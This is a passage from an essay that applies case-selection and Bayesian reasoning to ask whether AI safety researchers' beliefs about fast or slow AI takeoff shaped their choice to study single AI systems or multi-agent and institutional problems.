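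Dunning judges a natural experiment by how close the assignment is to random, how credible the statistical and causal models are, and how relevant the intervention is to the causal claim. Crasnow (2015) explains in *Natural Experiments and Pluralism in Political Science* that a study can do well on one of these and badly on another. Her main example is Susan Hyde's study of whether international observers affected fraud in Armenia's 2003 election. Countries that receive observers differ in many ways from countries that don't, so comparing countries would not show whether observers affect fraud. Comparing places within one election removes those differences, but it works only if the observers went to some places and not others for reasons unrelated to fraud.

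### Where the comparison falls short

Christiano, Hanson and Drexler each came to doubt foom by reasoning from what they already knew, and the same knowledge may have suggested what to study. This is clearest for Drexler, whose picture of AI as many services gave him both a reason to doubt foom and an obvious subject. His forecast may therefore have had no effect of its own on what he studied.

The comparison also has no control group, because Christiano, Hanson and Drexler all doubted foom. Yudkowsky, who expected foom and studied a single system, could serve as a control, but he differs from the other three in much more than his forecast.

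Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, describe a better way to choose a pair of cases, the most similar method. The two cases should be alike in every background condition that might matter, but differ in the supposed cause and in the outcome. In their example, Costa Rica and Benin could help to show whether wealth affects democracy. A simple statistical model using only the origin of a country's legal system and the latitude of its capital predicts about the same wealth for both, but Costa Rica's output per person was $5,486 and Benin's was $1,163. Seawright and Gerring admit that a model this crude gives only a superficial match.

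A matched comparison for takeoff would take two researchers with the same training, employer and age, only one of whom expected foom. Christiano, Hanson and Drexler share the supposed cause, doubt about foom, but differ in profession, generation and picture of advanced AI.

Christiano, Hanson and Drexler are also a natural choice for a comparison because they are known for different subjects. Seawright and Gerring warn that choosing cases by their outcome misleads anyone who treats the cases as representative. Choosing three people at random would not be much better. In one simulation, Seawright and Gerring drew 500 random samples of five cases and measured a variable that ran from 0 to 1, with a true average of 0.5. The samples' averages had a standard deviation of 0.128, compared with 0.009 for samples of a thousand cases. If a fifth of the researchers who doubt foom study a single AI system,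 three picked at random would include none of them about half the time.

In other simulations, Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) found that rules for selecting cases differ strongly in how reliably they lead to valid conclusions about causes. *A Careful Look at Modern Case Selection Methods* compared nine methods, and random sampling, influential cases and diverse cases generally did best. The three researchers are a diverse set only in their subjects, and Seawright and Gerring consider that kind of diversity useful for finding possible explanations. Testing an explanation takes cases that also differ in the supposed cause.

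Seawright and Gerring add that researchers who use several cases should check whether the cases are independent. The three cases here are not entirely independent, since Christiano and Hanson had read and answered each other's work.

The comparison does better on relevance, because it concerns real researchers choosing what to spend years on. It may therefore be more useful as a set of detailed histories than as a test. Crasnow reports that the philosopher and historian Mary Morgan draws a similar distinction. Morgan discusses the sociologist Robert Merton's study of a 1943 radio marathon with the singer Kate Smith, which led to an extraordinary jump in sales of American war bonds. In Morgan's account, Merton used the study to understand how the whole process worked instead of testing one hypothesis about it.

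### Seven rival explanations

At least seven other things could explain why Christiano studied one assistant while Hanson and Drexler did not. Each would leave different traces.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Training | People with the same training choose similar subjects, whatever they expect of takeoff. |
| Kind of AI expected | People change subject when they change their picture of advanced AI, even if their view of takeoff stays the same. |
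| Timelines | Among people who agree about takeoff, those who expect AI soon choose different subjects from those who expect it late. |
| Trust in institutions | People who agree about takeoff divide according to how far they trust governments, courts and markets. |
| Choosing a tractable part | Researchers say they simplified the problem on purpose, and add more systems or principals as they make progress. |
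| Personal interest | A researcher's subject resembles what he or she enjoyed before taking up AI safety. |
| Inheritance | Researchers take their problem from teachers and colleagues who expected foom, and keep it without the forecast. |

**Professional training** is an explanation that fits all three people well. According to Filan, Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, so he was still a student when he posed the steering problem. Learning theory is the mathematical study of how programs can learn from examples. A standard problem in the field has one learner and one source of correct answers, which resembles one assistant with one overseer. Hanson, an economist, turned to markets and law. Drexler, an engineer, described a collection of parts that each do a particular job.

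Training might also affect what people expect of takeoff. The website Reducing Suffering has a chart, first made in 2014, that compares commentators' takeoff forecasts with their years of work on commercial software. Its author also writes that people at MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute gave more weight to a sudden takeoff and were most impressed by elegant mathematics, while people in transhumanist organisations gave more weight to a gradual one and were most impressed by messy, complex systems. He made the chart in a few hours from people whose views he happened to know, and warns that it is not particularly trustworthy.

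If the pattern is real, a taste for elegant mathematics could lead people both to expect foom and to study one clean problem. The belief and the subject would then go together even if neither caused the other. Christiano helps separate this explanation from the takeoff one because he had a theorist's training but did not forecast foom. From his training alone, one would probably have expected him to study one learner, but from his takeoff beliefs one would have expected the opposite. Hanson and Drexler help less because both explanations lead to the same expectation for them.

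The **kind of AI** each person expected could also explain all three cases. Christiano expected companies to train increasingly general models with existing methods, and people who think about training naturally focus on a single model. Hanson expected ems and narrow programs, and Drexler expected services, all of which would be numerous from the start. This explanation is the hardest to separate from takeoff beliefs, because people's expectations about what AI will be usually include expectations about how it will arrive. The argument by Tomašev and colleagues for studying networks of agents helps a little to separate the two, because it does not depend on takeoff speed.

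**Timelines** explain less. Christiano told Filan that the chance of AI doing most of what people do, much faster, was 5 to 10% within ten years, about 25% within 20 and about 50% within 40. Hanson's much longer timeline gave him a reason to put off technical work. But a short timeline makes research urgent without determining what to research. Critch's timeline was also short, yet he recommended research on bargaining.

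**Trust in institutions** can lead researchers toward or away from a focus on a single AI system, so it may not be enough to explain Hanson's position. Hanson expects law and markets to cope with most of what AI brings. Shulman relied on governments to restrain competing companies, yet he put single-single alignment first. Someone who trusts institutions to settle conflicts between owners can leave those conflicts to them and study a single AI assistant. Testing this explanation would require asking researchers which problems they trust institutions to solve.

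Christiano's own reasons are mostly about choosing a tractable part of the problem. He cites the low cost of technical research, and he told Filan that he did not usually think about later risks because he was "not looking that far ahead". A wish for a simple problem might even affect people's forecasts. One participant in an online discussion of Christiano's views on takeoff described fast takeoff as a simplifying assumption, because they felt unable to predict what would happen between the first radical changes and superintelligence. For a person like that, the wish for a manageable problem leads to the assumption of a sudden takeoff, which reverses the order in the takeoff explanation.

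In 2021, Shah said that personal interest mattered more than the choice between alignment and coordination. He was discussing how people could do the most good, not why they had chosen their subjects. But researchers who agree with him have a reason to follow their interests, and their view of takeoff would then have very little effect on what they study. Almost anyone who spends ten years on a subject is interested in it by the end, so evidence that interest guided the choice has to come from earlier. Hanson's enthusiasm for betting markets, which he had before he argued about foom, is an example.

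**Inheritance** is the possibility that Christiano took over a problem that people who expected foom had already shaped. His conversation with Filan offers slight evidence for this. Asked what misalignment means, he gave the example of an AI system that wants the world to contain a lot of paperclips, which Bostrom had made famous in writing about one all-powerful system. But Christiano could have borrowed the example without borrowing the research problem, and he went on to describe a world with many such systems.

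Inheritance also differs from the other six because it only partly contradicts the takeoff explanation. If it is true, someone else's forecast, rather than Christiano's own, determined his subject. Inheritance would probably affect newcomers most. Hanson had heard Yudkowsky's arguments since 1998, but he already had a research programme of his own. Christiano was a graduate student when he posed his first problems, so he had less to give up.

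### What one exception in three is worth

A calculation can show how much the three cases favour one explanation over another. All the probabilities in it are invented, because nobody has measured them.

Suppose a researcher who rejects foom has a 20% chance of still studying one system if the takeoff explanation is right, and a 60% chance if a rival explanation is right. The rival might be that one system is the easiest case to study, whatever a researcher expects of takeoff. Christiano studied one system, and Hanson and Drexler did not.

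- If the takeoff explanation is right, the probability of this pattern is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128.
- If the rival is right, it is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096.

The cases therefore favour the takeoff explanation by 0.128 to 0.096, or four to three, even though Christiano is an exception to it. Someone who first thought the two explanations equally likely would now give the takeoff explanation a probability of 57%.

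If the rival implies a 30% chance instead of 60%, the probability of the pattern is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147. The cases then slightly favour the rival, and someone who started at even odds would give the takeoff explanation 47%. The rival fits better than the takeoff explanation if it implies any chance between 20% and about 49%. With either 30% or 60%, the three cases hardly move that person from even odds.

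The result also depends on which researchers are compared. Shah and Gleave doubted sudden jumps and focused on a single AI system, while Critch doubted that one system would take over and recommended work on several.

| Cases | Takeoff explanation (20%) | Rival (60%) | Rival (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, Hanson and Drexler | 0.128 | 0.096 | 0.147 |
| The same three with Shah, Gleave and Critch | 0.0041 | 0.0138 | 0.0093 |

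Both rival explanations fit the six people better than the takeoff explanation does, one by more than three to one and the other by more than two to one. But these six are not a random sample either. AI Impacts interviewed Shah and Gleave because they were optimistic, and Critch is well known partly because he argued for a different subject.

Choosing the three researchers by what they study removes even the small amount of evidence they provided. Suppose 100 researchers reject foom. If the takeoff explanation is right, 20 of them study one system and 80 study something else. If the 60% rival is right, 60 study one system and 40 study something else. Either way, someone looking for one researcher who studies one system and two who don't can find them. The probability of finding one exception in three is then 1 under both explanations, so the likelihood ratio is one to one. The calculation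 above would be fair only if whoever chose the three people hadn't known what they studied.

An explanation that uses facts about each person can fit the three cases much better. Suppose that their training gave Christiano an 80% chance of studying one system, Hanson 10% and Drexler 30%. The probability of the observed pattern would be 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504, almost four times as high as under the takeoff explanation. But it is easy to choose such numbers after seeing what each person did, and someone could fit equally good numbers to their birthplaces. The numbers would support the explanation only if people set them in advance and then correctly predicted the topics of researchers they had not yet looked at.

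In the strict version of the takeoff explanation, nobody studies a single system without expecting a foom. One exception is enough to refute it, even if the cases were chosen for their differences. Seawright and Gerring say that any deviant case can disconfirm a deterministic claim, provided it belongs to the population the claim is about. A defender of the strict version could argue that Christiano does not belong to that population, because he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. Shah is harder to exclude, since his estimates imply at most about 14% for a sudden takeoff.

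Probably few people hold the strict version, though, and a single exception is little evidence against the weaker one, in which expecting foom is one influence among several. Testing the weaker version would require more researchers, chosen without regard to what they study. If six out of ten such researchers who rejected foom studied one system, the result would favour the 60% rival by about 46 to 1. If two did, it would favour the takeoff explanation by about 28 to 1. Distinguishing 20% from 30% would be much harder. Even if 30 out of 100 researchers studied one system, the result would favour 30% by only about 17 to 1.

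### Researchers who changed their view of takeoff

A stronger comparison would look at what people worked on before and after they changed their view of takeoff. Each person would be compared with their earlier self, so their training, early interests and most of their character would stay the same. If the takeoff explanation is right, people who stop expecting foom should move towards work on several systems or institutions more often than people whose view stays the same.

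It is important to include people whose view stayed the same, because the whole field has been changing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 out of 40 researchers who gave up on foom later moved to work on several systems, and so did 6 out of 40 who had not changed their minds. The first group alone would suggest an effect of 25 percentage points. But 15% of the second group moved without changing their forecast, so takeoff beliefs could explain at most about 10 points. Dates matter too, because studying markets of AI agents may lead a researcher to expect a gradual takeoff, and a survey taken once would not show which came first.

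Some changes of view are documented, but rarely with a record of what people did next. One reader of Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* wrote that the essay, especially its discussion of chimpanzees and humans, had moved them towards expecting a continuous takeoff. Another said it had changed how they talked about the subject. A third moved the other way, having expected a better argument from somebody who had put so much thought into it. The essay is about as close to an intervention as this subject offers, and somebody could trace what the persuaded and unpersuaded readers later worked on. That comparison would still not be a natural experiment, because the two groups probably differed beforehand.

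Ben Goertzel, who has led companies that try to build general AI, is another possible case. Reducing Suffering quotes him as saying in 2011 that systems based on OpenCog, an AI architecture, very likely had the properties needed for a hard takeoff. In 2014 he said that he tended to agree with the arguments against foom and expected a "semihard" takeoff that would last a few years and involve many people, systems and institutions. The two statements are compatible, since he could think a hard takeoff was possible without thinking it was likely. Because he was building AI systems, his choice of work is weak evidence about why safety researchers pose problems as they do.

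Shlegeris is the most informative case, because he had worked with Christiano on amplification and has described how his views changed. In his 2022 post on takeoff speeds, he said he had mostly come to accept a slow takeoff, but that for some time he had not realised how much his picture of AI development still assumed a fast one. The new forecast led him to think that people worried about catastrophe should work out which parts of the alignment problem companies would neglect, and concentrate on those. He did not conclude that researchers should turn to conflicts between AI systems.

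That is one person's account of his own thinking, given while explaining how other people should plan their work. But the delay he describes would complicate any study of this kind. If a forecast can keep shaping researchers' thinking after they have given it up, a study that looked at their work a year later might find no change and wrongly conclude that the forecast had never mattered.
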